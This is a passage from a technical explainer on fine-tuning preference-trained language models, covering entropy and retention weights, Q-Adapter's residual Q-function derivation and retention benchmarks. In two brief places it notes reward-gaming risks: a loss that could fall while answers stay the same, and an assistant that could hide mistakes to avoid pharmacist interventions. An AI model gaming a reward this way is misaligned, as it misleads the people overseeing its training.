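Taken literally, though, the two constraints rule out any extra diversity. RLHF's optimum already has the smallest divergence of any model with its average reward. A different model that met both constraints would score at least as well on the RLHF objective, but that objective has only one optimum. The constraints therefore have to be looser than stated. In practice they are, because Pan and colleagues choose the multipliers by hand instead of solving for them, so their guarantee of quality depends on which multipliers they choose.

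Their loss for preference pairs is also algebraically identical to that of Soft Preference Learning, which is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tilde\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\alpha_0\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Wang and colleagues also arrived at this loss, as a suggestion for loosening DPO. Pan and colleagues nevertheless report different results for the two methods. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Soft Preference Learning scored 6.71 out of 10 for quality, their own method scored 7.31, and ordinary preference training scored 7.80. They attribute the instability of Soft Preference Learning to its separation of entropy from cross-entropy, but their own loss separates the two in the same way. The weights or the training settings are a more likely cause.

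A second version, which did better, drops the divergence constraint and with it the reference model, leaving $\pi\propto\exp(\mu_1 r)$. On all four models tested, average diversity and quality were both higher than with ordinary preference training, though the gain in quality was within the noise on the two larger models. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed from the original models', even though this objective has no term for retaining old knowledge. Training lasted one pass over the data at a very low learning rate, so the models stayed close to the originals. A model can evidently retain a lot without a retention term if training is short.

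### Same formula, different purposes

Putting the published settings side by side shows how far apart the methods are:

| Method | Entropy weight | Retention weight | Exponent on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 to 0.09 |
| EntroPO | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Constrained entropy, with reference | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Constrained entropy, no reference | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
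| Q-Adapter, usual setting | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first four methods are designed for diversity, so their developers want an exponent below 1. Q-Adapter is designed for retention, but its exponent is far lower than that of any other method here that keeps a reference model.

Wang and colleagues also wanted retention in their robot experiments, but their exponents were apparently above 1. Their retention weights were 0.17 for the running robot and 0.01 for the other two. If they used the same entropy weights as in their KL-penalised runs, the exponents were about 1.3, 10 and 100. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that an exponent above 1 is equivalent to using the original model's log-probability as an extra reward under a KL penalty.

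An exponent of 1 is the natural starting point for the chain because it leaves the answers about eye drops unchanged. A lower exponent makes sense if the developer's preference training left the assistant too repetitive, and a higher one makes sense if the assistant is usually right but erratic.

### Entropy of the next token or of the whole answer

The formulas above refer to the entropy of complete answers, which is the expected sum of the next-token entropies. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that this differs from the average token entropy researchers often monitor during training, and none of these measures shows whether the likely answers are correct.

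A method that learns from whole preference pairs handles the sum automatically. Reinforcement learning has to assign credit to individual tokens, and here implementations differ. Wang and colleagues write the credit for the token at step $t$ as

$$\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\Big(r(s_{t'},a_{t'})-\tilde\alpha\,c_{t'}\log\pi(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})\Big).$$

The correct gradient has $c_{t'}=1$ at every step. The common shortcut has $c_{t'}=1$ at the current step and 0 afterwards. Another published version counts the current step twice, with $c_{t'}=2$ at that step and 1 afterwards.

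Suppose the assistant can open with "Ask", which has only one possible ending, or with "Yes", which has four. All five answers earn the same reward, and the retention weight is zero. The correct gradient makes the five answers equally likely, so the assistant opens with "Yes" 80% of the time. The shortcut leaves out the entropy of what follows "Yes", which lowers the figure to 50%. Counting the current step's entropy twice gives 67%.

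On the simulated running robot, the double-counting version failed completely, averaging a reward of −115 at the same entropy weight as the correct gradient. The shortcut's best run scored 6,049, against 5,897 for the correct gradient's best, but its average was much lower. The correct gradient mainly reduced the number of runs that got stuck in poor solutions. The shortcut used an entropy weight of 0.01 rather than 0.135, so more tuning might narrow the gap.

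### Why sampling temperature is not a substitute

If the retention weight stays fixed, raising the entropy weight from $\alpha_0$ to $\tilde\alpha$ turns the optimal DPO model into

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha_0/\tilde\alpha}.$$

Sampling from the DPO model at a temperature of $\tilde\alpha/\alpha_0$ would need no new training, but it does not produce the distribution in the formula. Ordinary temperature renormalises at every step, whereas the formula renormalises once, over complete answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the supposed equivalence a common misconception.

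If a model choosing among the same five answers opens with "Yes" or "Ask" equally often and chooses evenly among the four endings of "Yes", a token-level temperature of 2 changes nothing, because every choice is already even. Applying that temperature to whole answers takes the square root of each answer's probability (0.5 for "Ask" and 0.125 for each "Yes" answer) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the total for "Yes" from 50% to 67%. An exponent of 2 instead of one half would lower it from 50% to 20%.

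Tomihari and Sato give the exact correction. For an exponent $\kappa$, whole-answer tempering multiplies the token-level odds of $a$ against $b$ by

$$\exp\!\big((1-\kappa)(H_\kappa(a)-H_\kappa(b))\big),$$

where $H_\kappa$ is the Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy, of the continuations after each token. For four equally likely endings it is $\log 4$. Tomihari and Sato state the result for exponents above 1, where it favours tokens with few, predictable continuations. The algebra also holds below 1, but the preference reverses. The correction disappears at the last token, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves, because nothing follows it. Earlier in an answer it can be huge. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) constructs a model of two-token texts for which the two kinds of tempering produce almost entirely different outputs.

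Experiments also show that temperature is a poor replacement. At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model of Slocum and colleagues began a story about a doctor sensibly but then produced fragments of code and non-words. Yu and colleagues varied the temperature of an agent trained without the extra entropy term from 0.5 to 1.8. The agent never matched EntroPO, and its performance got worse above 0.9.

Soft Preference Learning probably stays coherent because training compares pairs of fluent answers. This teaches the model to favour one answer less strongly over the other, and gives it little reason to raise the probability of gibberish. The mathematics doesn't explain the coherence. With an exponent below 1, whole-answer tempering favours openings that lead to many different continuations, and a sentence that has stopped making sense can continue in more ways than one that still does. The exact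 optimum could well be less coherent than token-level sampling.

### Does a large entropy weight let in bad answers?

Slocum and colleagues defend whole-answer tempering because it preserves the order of the answers, so the best one remains the most likely. It does, but bad answers can still become much more common in total. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability on a thousand good answers and 0.1% on a million bad ones, spread evenly within each group. With an exponent of one half, each good answer is still about a thousand times as likely as each bad one. But there are a thousand times as many bad ones, so the model now gives a bad answer about half the time.

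The new reward can counteract this if it scores the bad answers lower. At an entropy weight of 1, bringing them back to 0.1% would take a reward difference of about 6.9. The entropy of a long answer can easily outweigh that difference. A 200-token answer with an average entropy of 0.5 per token has a total entropy of 100. At Q-Adapter's usual setting, its net entropy bonus would be 99, while the three ibuprofen answers differ in reward by at most 2.

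Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as they raised the entropy weight, though even their highest setting never produced mostly nonsense. They recommend a value between DPO's and the one that gives proportional answers. Yu and colleagues found that their results were stable over a reasonable range and declined only when the entropy weight was far above the retention weight. They attribute that decline to vanishing gradients.

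Pan and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model on its own answers to mathematics questions. Entropy surged and the reward dropped sharply. Wrong answers earned no reward, so on questions the model got wrong, the easiest way to improve the objective was to become more random, which produced more wrong answers. They fixed this by applying the entropy term only to correct outputs, which made training much more stable. The resulting models were about as accurate as an RLHF model on a single attempt and better over many attempts.

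The different outcomes fit the explanation based on training data. Soft Preference Learning and EntroPO learned from a fixed set of answers, while Pan and colleagues' model kept producing new ones, so it could move towards the flawed optimum. Q-Adapter also trains on fixed pairs, which probably protects it from its very large entropy weight. If the pharmacy chain switched to reinforcement learning with the same weights, it would lose that protection. The chain also couldn't easily copy the fix, because a preference pair shows which answer is better, not whether either is correct.

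### Changing the weights after training

The chain may discover after training that its assistant has become too cautious. Q-Adapter seems to offer an easy remedy. Its adapter learns the *residual Q-function* $\hat Q$, the soft Q-function of the combined objective minus $\lambda$ times that of the original, and the customised model chooses tokens by

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\tilde\alpha}\right).$$

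Both weights appear in the formula, so the chain could change them without retraining. But both also affect $\hat Q$ itself, which for text satisfies

$$\hat Q(s,a)=r_2(s,a)+\gamma\,\tilde\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat Q(s',a')+\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a'\mid s')}{\tilde\alpha}\right).$$

An adapter trained with one pair of weights learns to estimate the value of each token assuming the model continues with those weights. Changing the weights after training therefore gives exact results only at the last token, where $\hat Q$ is just the reward.

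The error can reverse the model's choice of opening. In the example with five answers, suppose the pharmacists' reward is 1.5 for "Ask", 2 for the "Yes" answer that tells the customer to take the tablets two hours apart, and 0 for the other three "Yes" answers. With both weights at 1, $\hat Q$ is 1.5 for "Ask" and 0.95 for "Yes", since most "Yes" answers are poor, and the optimal model opens with "Yes" 37% of the time. If the chain retrained with both weights at 0.1, the model would reliably follow "Yes" with the good ending, and "Yes" would rise to 97%. If it only changed the weights at inference, the old $\hat Q$ would still reflect mostly poor endings, and "Yes" would fall to 0.4%.

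Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, build on a related approximation. An earlier method, DeRa, runs the reference model and the preference-trained model together and mixes their logits:

$$m\,h_{\mathrm{trained}}+(1-m)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

This approximates dividing the KL weight by $m$. With $m=10$, it gives the same wrong 0.4% in the example, because it also works one token at a time. It changes the entropy and retention weights together, so the exponent on the reference model stays at 1. However, the algebra doesn't require the two coefficients to add up to one, and choosing them freely would approximate any pair of weights.

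Moderate changes can work well despite the error. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained a small reasoning model to imitate such a mixture. With $m=1.5$, it solved 41% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 37.5% for the fully trained model in the mixture, and its solutions were slightly shorter. With $m=10$, accuracy fell to the reference model's 30%, though the model used about half as many tokens.

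Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. To reduce this, Zhu and colleagues trained a single extra layer and mixed the outputs obtained with and without it. On Qwen2.5-7B, increasing $m$ from 0.5 to 2 raised the score for the first reply in a conversation from 8.17 to 8.51 out of 10, but lowered the score for the second from 7.53 to 5.58. Mixing two full models at $m=2$ scored 8.28 on the second reply, so the decline seems to come from the added layer rather than from mixing.

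The chain could avoid the token-by-token error by choosing among complete answers. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, draw several candidates from the original model and pick one with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\tilde\alpha}+\Big(\frac{\alpha_0}{\tilde\alpha}-1\Big)\log\pi_1(y\mid x)\Big).$$

Subtracting 1 accounts for the original model having already favoured its likely answers when it produced the candidates. Both weights can change at any time. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ candidates. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino also tune the weights on a small set of questions with known answers. The chain could do the same with a few dozen replies that its pharmacists have checked.

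The method needs an explicit score for $r_2$, and long answers can require a prohibitive number of candidates. With an exponent of one half, a draft whose log-probability is 40 lower than another's gets almost 500 million times its selection weight. Unless the pharmacists' reward offsets this, the chain would nearly always send out the least likely draft of the batch. When the entropy and retention weights are equal, the log-probability drops out and the selection depends only on the pharmacists' reward.

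## Learning the change from preference pairs

After choosing its two weights, the pharmacy chain still has to find the model that maximises the objective. It has the downloaded assistant and pairs of answers in which pharmacists marked the better one, but no formula for the new reward. Q-Adapter uses these pairs to train an adapter that represents how the soft Q-function should change. The idea comes from residual Q-learning, which assumed that the new reward was known.

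### The residual Q-function

With $Q_1$ as the soft Q-function of the original objective and $\tilde Q$ as that of the combined one, the residual Q-function is

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\tilde Q(s,a)-\lambda Q_1(s,a).$$

Both terms on the right depend on the original reward, which the chain doesn't know. Each of them is an immediate reward plus the soft value of the next context $s'$:

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\lambda r_1(s,a)+r_2(s,a)+\gamma\tilde V(s'),\qquad Q_1(s,a)=r_1(s,a)+\gamma V_1(s').$$

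Subtracting $\lambda$ times the second equation from the first removes $r_1$ and leaves

$$\hat Q(s,a)=r_2(s,a)+\gamma\big[\tilde V(s')-\lambda V_1(s')\big].$$

The two soft values still depend on $r_1$. If the original model is optimal, however, $\lambda Q_1(s',a')$ equals $\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a'\mid s')+\lambda V_1(s')$, and so

$$\tilde Q(s',a')=\hat Q(s',a')+\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a'\mid s')+\lambda V_1(s').$$

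The last term is the same for every token $a'$. It therefore raises $\tilde V(s')$ by exactly $\lambda V_1(s')$, which the square bracket then subtracts. What remains is a *residual value* that the chain can compute from $\hat Q$ and the original model:

$$\hat V(s)=\tilde\alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\tilde\alpha}\right),\qquad \hat Q(s,a)=r_2(s,a)+\gamma\hat V(s').$$

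A finished answer has a residual value of zero. The same substitution in the formula for the optimal policy gives the customised model's token probabilities, now with the normalising term written out:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a\mid s)-\hat V(s)}{\tilde\alpha}\right).$$

This example returns to the ibuprofen question, with both weights set to 1. The original assistant opens with "Yes" 90% of the time. After "Yes", it stops with probability 2/3 and adds "but check" with probability 1/3. After "Ask", it always continues to "Ask first". The pharmacists' rewards of 0, 1 and 2 come at the end of the answer.

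| Choice | Original probability | $\hat Q$ | Customised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with "Yes" | 90% | 0.45 | 66% |
| Open with "Ask" | 10% | 2 | 34% |
| After "Yes", stop | 67% | 0 | 42% |
| After "Yes", add "but check" | 33% | 1 | 58% |

Opening with "Yes" has a residual Q-value of 0.45 because it leaves both "Yes" answers possible. Multiplying the probabilities along each answer gives 28%, 38% and 34%, the same result as tilting the probabilities of whole answers by their reward.

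### When the new reward is known

Li, Tang and colleagues turn the equation for $\hat Q$ into an update rule. They start from any guess, compute $r_2+\gamma\hat V$ for every context and token, and use the result as the next guess. If the first guess in the example is zero everywhere, the first round gets the final tokens right but leaves both opening tokens at zero. The second round gives them 0.45 and 2. Each round carries the reward back by one token, so an answer of 500 tokens could need 500 rounds.

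There are too many possible contexts to store in a table, so the method uses a neural network instead. The network is trained on recorded steps, each containing a context, an action, the new reward $r_2$ for that action and the next context $s'$. The loss is half the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target $r_2+\gamma\hat V(s')$. A separate copy of the network computes $\hat V$ so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

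The sum over actions in $\hat V$ is impossible to compute for continuous actions, such as steering angles. A second algorithm therefore trains a policy network and estimates the value from actions the network samples.

A third method needs no further training of the policy. It uses a model of the environment to predict where each action leads, and searches the resulting tree of possible futures. At the edge of the tree, the original policy takes over, and the search adds up the new reward it collects. This estimate is biased because the customised policy would behave differently, but the bias matters less as the tree grows. Text would suit this search in one respect, because the next context is always known, but the chain would still need a way to score drafts.

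### Turning the equation round

One option for the chain is to fit a reward model to the pharmacists' pairs and then apply one of these algorithms. Li and colleagues object that errors in a reward model learned from limited data would carry over into $\hat Q$, and that the extra stage costs computation. They skip it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma\hat V_\theta(s').$$

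Here $Q_\theta$ is the output of a network with trainable parameters $\theta$, and $\hat V_\theta$ is the residual value computed from that output. Residual Q-functions and new rewards correspond one-to-one, so a network that outputs Q-values can be trained as if it were a reward model. Li and colleagues say that inverse preference learning, a method from robot control, inspired this step.

The loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to the implied reward and adds a squared penalty:

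$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_\theta(s^w_t,a^w_t)-\sum_t r_\theta(s^l_t,a^l_t)\Big)+\beta\sum_t\big(r_\theta(s^w_t,a^w_t)^2+r_\theta(s^l_t,a^l_t)^2\big)\Big].$$

The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected answers. The weight $\beta$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1, multiplies the squares of the implied rewards and stops those rewards from growing without limit. It is unrelated to the KL weight in DPO.

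### Training and generating text

In each training step, the frozen original model and the adapted model both process a batch of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers. At every position, the program combines their outputs into $\hat V_\theta$ by summing over the whole vocabulary, then computes the implied rewards and the loss. Only the adapter's weights change. Training doesn't require the model to generate answers, so each step is much simpler than in PPO.

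Li and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 8, with about 3 million parameters, for a model with 8 billion. They stored the frozen weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, processed 512 pairs per update and cut texts off at 512 tokens. Three passes over the data took about ten hours on four consumer graphics cards. The training commands published with their code specify three passes for one of their two datasets and two for the other.

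Generating text also takes two runs of the network for each token, one with the LoRA layers on and one with them off. The program then combines the two outputs using the formula for $\tilde\pi$.

Language models normally save their intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid processing the whole text again. Q-Adapter has to save two sets because the adapter changes those results. Saving both reduced generation time by 25% compared with running the network twice. An ordinary LoRA adapter doesn't need a second run, since its owner can add the correction to the original weights and keep a single model. Q-Adapter can't be merged this way because it needs the original outputs separately, although an operator with enough memory could keep two full copies and run them at the same time.

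At the published retention weight of 0.01, the chain could probably skip the second run with almost no difference in the result. Even if the original model gives a token a probability of one in a million, the retention term lowers that token's odds relative to a near-certain token by only 13%.

### What the loss amounts to

We can rewrite Q-Adapter's loss without any Q-values. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the token probabilities and solving for $Q_\theta$ gives

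$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\tilde\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+\hat V_\theta(s),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the customised model at its current stage of training. With $\gamma=1$, as in the published experiments, the implied reward becomes

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\tilde\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+\hat V_\theta(s)-\hat V_\theta(s').$$

Summing over an answer cancels the values of all the intermediate contexts. The value of the prompt remains, but it is the same for both answers and disappears when we subtract one sum from the other. If a finished answer has a value of zero and $\beta=0$, the loss is

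$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tilde\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\alpha_0\log\frac{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the loss of Soft Preference Learning, and also the decomposed form of DPO that Wang and colleagues suggested. If the two weights are equal, it is the DPO loss with their shared value as the KL weight. Li and colleagues don't make this reduction themselves.

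Apart from the squared penalty, the chain could train the same objective by changing one coefficient in a DPO program. It could also train a single network to output the final logits directly and generate text with that network alone.

The reduction requires $\gamma=1$. In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Li and colleagues used 0.99 but summed the rewards without discounting, so 1% of each intermediate value stays in the sum instead of cancelling. This can matter in a long answer, because the adapter can change its estimate of a context's value without changing the probability of any token.

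### The value after the last token

The code also has to set the value of a finished answer to zero. A language model produces logits after an end-of-text marker just as it does anywhere else, and a program could easily compute a residual value from them. The preference loss would then include the difference between the residual values of the preferred and rejected answers. Training could reduce the loss by lowering the value after preferred answers and raising it after rejected ones. The assistant would appear to be learning the pharmacists' preferences while its answers stayed the same.

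The loss function that Li and colleagues printed in their first version takes the values of the next contexts as an input, but doesn't show how the program sets them after the last token. The only code in the conference version is for generating text. The paper's formula is therefore equivalent to decomposed DPO, and so is the program if its values after the last token are zero.

The printed function also differs from the formula in ways that affect the result. It divides each answer's total reward by the padded length of the texts in the batch, which is the same for both answers in a pair, and it averages the squared rewards over tokens instead of summing them.

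Suppose that both answers in a pair have 100 tokens, the padded length is also 100, and the pharmacists always choose the same answer. Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two total rewards grows, so training keeps widening it. With a penalty of 0.1, and assuming the network can spread an answer's reward evenly over its tokens, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 5 for the formula and about 210 for the printed function. An entropy weight of 1 turns these gaps directly into differences in log-probability, so the two versions allow very different amounts of change.

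The function also labels the half of the batch named "rejected" as correct. Either the program put the preferred answers in that half or the listing contains a mistake. The adapters learned the new preferences, which suggests that the code used for training had the right order.

### Why the published settings don't erase the original model

At the published settings, the exponent on the original model's probabilities is 0.01, so the optimum keeps almost nothing of the original model. A model at that optimum could hardly write a sentence, but Q-Adapter's models write fluently and keep most of their benchmark scores.

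The starting point probably explains much of this. In theory, the residual Q-function contains only the change. If the pharmacists had no preferences and the two weights were equal, $\hat Q$ would be zero everywhere. An adapter that represented only the change would therefore start at zero. In the printed code, however, $Q_\theta$ starts out as the original model's own logits, so the first customised model is

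$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_1(a\mid s)^{(1+\alpha_0)/\tilde\alpha}.$$

With the published weights, training therefore starts almost exactly at the original model and moves towards an optimum that has nearly forgotten it.

This explanation is an inference from the printed code and from LoRA's usual starting values. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues mention adding a new linear output layer, which casts some doubt on the explanation. If that layer had started from random values, the adapter would have started with random Q-values. But a new layer that scored all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have more than 500 million weights, and Li and colleagues report only about 6 million trainable parameters. The trained adapter must therefore have used the model's existing output layer, or any new layer must have been almost entirely frozen.

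The starting point also changes which pairs the model learns from. DPO starts with a gap of zero between the implied rewards of any two answers, so all pairs have equal influence at first. With Q-Adapter's formula and settings, the initial gap is roughly the difference between the answers' log-probabilities under the original model. Suppose the log-probabilities are −60 for the preferred answer and −100 for the rejected one. The gap starts at 40 in the right direction, so the pair has practically no influence on training. If the pharmacists had preferred the less likely answer, the gap would be −40 and the pair would have about twice the influence it has at the start of DPO.

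So the loss mostly leaves the original model unchanged where it already agrees with the pharmacists by a wide margin. The theoretical optimum is different because it assumes enough comparisons of the same two answers to estimate how strongly people prefer one. With a single label per pair, a gap of 40 in the right direction fits the data even better than a gap of 1. Dividing by the text length, as in the first version's code, would weaken this effect. At a length of 512, gaps of 40 and −40 become 0.08 and −0.08, and both pairs have nearly equal influence.

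The adapter's low rank also limits how far the model can move. A rank-8 correction to a weight matrix can only change that layer's output along eight directions, however long training lasts. But the DPO and PPO models in the comparison also started from the original model and had LoRA adapters of the same size, so low rank can't explain why Q-Adapter generally kept more of the original model's abilities. Low rank doesn't guarantee that a model keeps them either, since one of the PPO models lost most of its ability to solve mathematics problems and follow instructions.

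The squared penalty is specific to Q-Adapter, and its effect depends on the weights. When the weights are equal, an implied reward of zero means no change from the original model, so the penalty pulls the customised model back towards it. At an exponent of 0.01, an implied reward of zero corresponds to the nearly flat distribution that the theory predicts, so the penalty pulls the model away from the original, though only weakly. For two 200-token answers with a gap of 40, the penalty's pull at $\beta=0.1$ is about 2% as strong as the pull from a pair the model ranks badly wrong. At these settings, the penalty's main benefit may be to stop the model from widening its gaps indefinitely.

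The two versions of the paper differ greatly in their weights:

| | July 2024 | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy weight $\tilde\alpha$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Retention weight $\alpha_0$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Exponent at the start | 20 | 1.01 |
| Exponent at the optimum | 10 | 0.01 |

In the first version, the formula sharpens the original model instead of flattening it. If the original answered "Yes" 80% of the time, an exponent of 20 would make it answer "Yes" almost always, even before any training. In the conference version, the theoretical optimum is at the other extreme and strongly flattens the original model. Li and colleagues don't explain either choice. They reported good retention with both sets of weights, which is hard to account for if the exponent was what protected the original model.

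An experiment could test this directly by using the chain to train one adapter with a retention weight of 0.01 and another with a weight of zero, keeping everything else the same. If both showed the same amount of forgetting, the retention term would not be what prevents it at these settings.

The chain could also make the adapter start at zero without losing the original model by defining $Q_\theta$ as the adapted model's logits minus the frozen model's. With both weights at 1, adding $\log\pi_1$ restores the frozen logits up to a constant, so the final probabilities are exactly those of the adapted model. This is ordinary DPO with a LoRA adapter, plus the squared penalty if the chain keeps it. Generating each token takes only one run of the network.

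### Logits as Q-values

Q-Adapter uses logits as Q-values, but training a model to predict text determines its logits only up to a constant in each context. Adding 10 to every logit in a context leaves all the probabilities the same. Q-values can't be shifted this way once the reward is fixed, because the value of one context has to be consistent with the reward and the value of the next context.

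Suppose the residual value computed from the logits is 20 before the assistant writes "pharmacist" and 12 afterwards. If "pharmacist" was nearly certain, its Q-value is also about 20, and the implied reward for writing it is 8. This reward comes from an offset that prediction training does not constrain, not from any preference the pharmacists expressed.

*ShiQ* (2025) addresses this mismatch with a method for applying Q-learning to language models. It reports that a plain Q-learning update on a model's logits works poorly, and derives a loss that adjusts for how language models differ from ordinary Q-functions. The training data can come from other models, and the reward can apply to single tokens as well as whole answers.

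Q-Adapter's preference loss avoids most of the problem because the offsets cancel when $\gamma=1$, but its squared penalty does not. An accidental reward of 8 adds $0.1\times64=6.4$ to the formula's loss at a single token, while an undecided preference pair adds only 0.69 for the whole answer. If the original model's logits contain jumps of this size, early training will mostly smooth them out. That wouldn't change the answers directly, but the adapter has only 3 million parameters and uses the same ones to adjust both the offsets and the probabilities.

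Learning from whole answers also avoids the update rule's slow spread of reward. The Bradley-Terry loss compares the total rewards of whole answers, so one training step can affect the first token as well as the last.

### What preference pairs leave open

Every residual Q-function implies exactly one new reward, but the pharmacists' pairs don't fully determine either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs leave a constant for each prompt undetermined, which doesn't affect the optimal customised model.

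The missing constant becomes a problem if the chain wants to use the learned reward for something else, such as sending a customer to a human whenever the assistant's best draft has a low reward. The pairs can't support such a rule. Pharmacists who compare two bad answers about a rare drug interaction will still mark one as better, and their choice doesn't show that both were unacceptable. The chain would have to ask them to rate answers on an absolute scale as well.

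Like the original reward, the new one can't be traced to particular tokens. A total reward of 2 for "Ask first" could come entirely from "first", or half from each token.

Without the penalty, Q-Adapter's loss is the same for every division of the reward. Li and colleagues cite the loss's invariance to shifts as a reason for adding the penalty, and the penalty does pick out a solution. Two rewards of 1 add 2 to the sum of squares, while a single reward of 2 adds 4, so the penalty is lower when the reward is spread evenly. The penalty also determines the constant for each prompt. If two answers have the same length and their total rewards differ by 4, the penalty is lowest when those totals are 2 and −2.

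This makes the learned rewards stable but arbitrary. If the chain plotted $r_\theta$ for each word of an answer, the plot might seem to explain what the pharmacists liked, but it would partly reflect the method's bias towards small squares. Comparisons between answers that branch from the same point are safer to interpret. For example, comparing two continuations of "Yes" can show how much "but check" adds.

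The data also don't determine some differences in reward between whole answers. Suppose pharmacists compared "Yes" with "Yes, but check", and "Ask first" with "See a doctor", but never compared an answer from one pair with an answer from the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding any constant to the rewards of both answers in one pair wouldn't change how well the reward fits these choices. But the constant would change how often the optimal model refers the customer to somebody else. The network will set this constant by generalising from other prompts and from its starting point, so the chain should collect pairs that connect the different kinds of advice it cares about.

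### Learning from interventions

People can also reveal a new reward by intervening when they dislike what a system is doing. *MEReQ* (2024) applies this idea to robots. A person watches the robot follow its original policy and takes over when its behaviour departs from what they want. The method uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a residual reward, the difference between the person's reward and the one behind the original policy. It then runs residual Q-learning with that residual reward. Because it infers only this difference and not the person's whole reward, it can learn from fewer interventions.

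A pharmacist could watch the assistant's replies appear and finish a reply by hand when it starts to go wrong. If they take over after "Yes, you can take both", the pharmacy chain learns roughly where the answer went wrong, which a comparison of two finished answers doesn't show. The correction also starts from a context the assistant actually reached.

Interventions can also miss bad answers. A pharmacist who is busy with another customer may let one through, and the data will look as if the pharmacist had approved it. If the chain just penalised each intervention, the assistant could earn a higher reward by making its mistakes harder to notice. Inferring the reward from what the pharmacist writes after taking over reduces this risk, because the correction shows what a better answer would have been.

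## Retention and adaptation in the published experiments

A customised model should follow the new preference and still do what the original did well, so an experiment has to measure both. Li and colleagues tested Q-Adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2024. This Llama model is well behind current open models, but it suits the theory because Meta had already trained it on preferences with DPO.

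### Four domains

The first test used a dataset that sorts instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000, into four domains: academy, business, entertainment and literature. Each domain has its own preferred style of answer, and Li and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each.

Li and colleagues compared Q-Adapter with four other methods, all using LoRA adapters. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the preferred answers and ignores the rejected ones. Replay does the same but mixes in the original model's own answers to the training prompts. DPO and PPO penalise divergence from the original model. PPO also needs a reward model, which they trained on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

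They measured retention with five benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and MMLU Pro is a harder version. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, BBH tests reasoning, and IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a minimum length. To measure adaptation, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. These are the results for the academy domain, in per cent:

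| Model | MMLU | MMLU Pro | GSM8K | BBH | IFEval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7 | 37.4 | 84.5 | 48.9 | 79.2 | – |
| Q-Adapter | 66.4 | 36.4 | 77.9 | 47.3 | 68.1 | 55.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 42.6 | 60.6 | – |
| Replay | 63.9 | 34.1 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 65.9 | 54.6 |
| DPO | 62.1 | 32.7 | 72.9 | 45.8 | 63.7 | 53.9 |
| PPO | 65.9 | 34.6 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 65.9 | 53.4 |

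Q-Adapter had the highest score of any customised model in 19 of 20 comparisons, which covered five benchmarks in each of four domains. The exception was BBH in the business domain, where replay and supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher. Some of the margins are tiny, such as the 77.4 to 77.3 lead over replay on GSM8K in the literature domain, which is about two questions out of 1,319. Still, Q-Adapter is unlikely to have come first in 19 of 20 comparisons by luck.

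Q-Adapter reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it. Averaged over the four domains, it lost about 1 point on MMLU, 7 on GSM8K and 10 on IFEval, while DPO lost 6, 11 and 16. For the pharmacy chain, the IFEval loss would probably matter most, because a business gives its assistant many instructions about what every answer must contain. Part of that loss may come from a change of style. One IFEval prompt asks for an article of more than 800 words, and a model that has learned to answer briefly will fail it more often, even if its ability to interpret instructions hasn't declined.

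Li and colleagues also tracked MMLU during training in the academy domain. Q-Adapter's score stayed fairly stable, while the scores for DPO and replay fell significantly. The amount of forgetting under DPO therefore depends on when training stops. Li and colleagues plotted only MMLU for these checkpoints, so we can't tell whether DPO had learned the new style before most of the forgetting occurred.

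### Did the models learn the new style?

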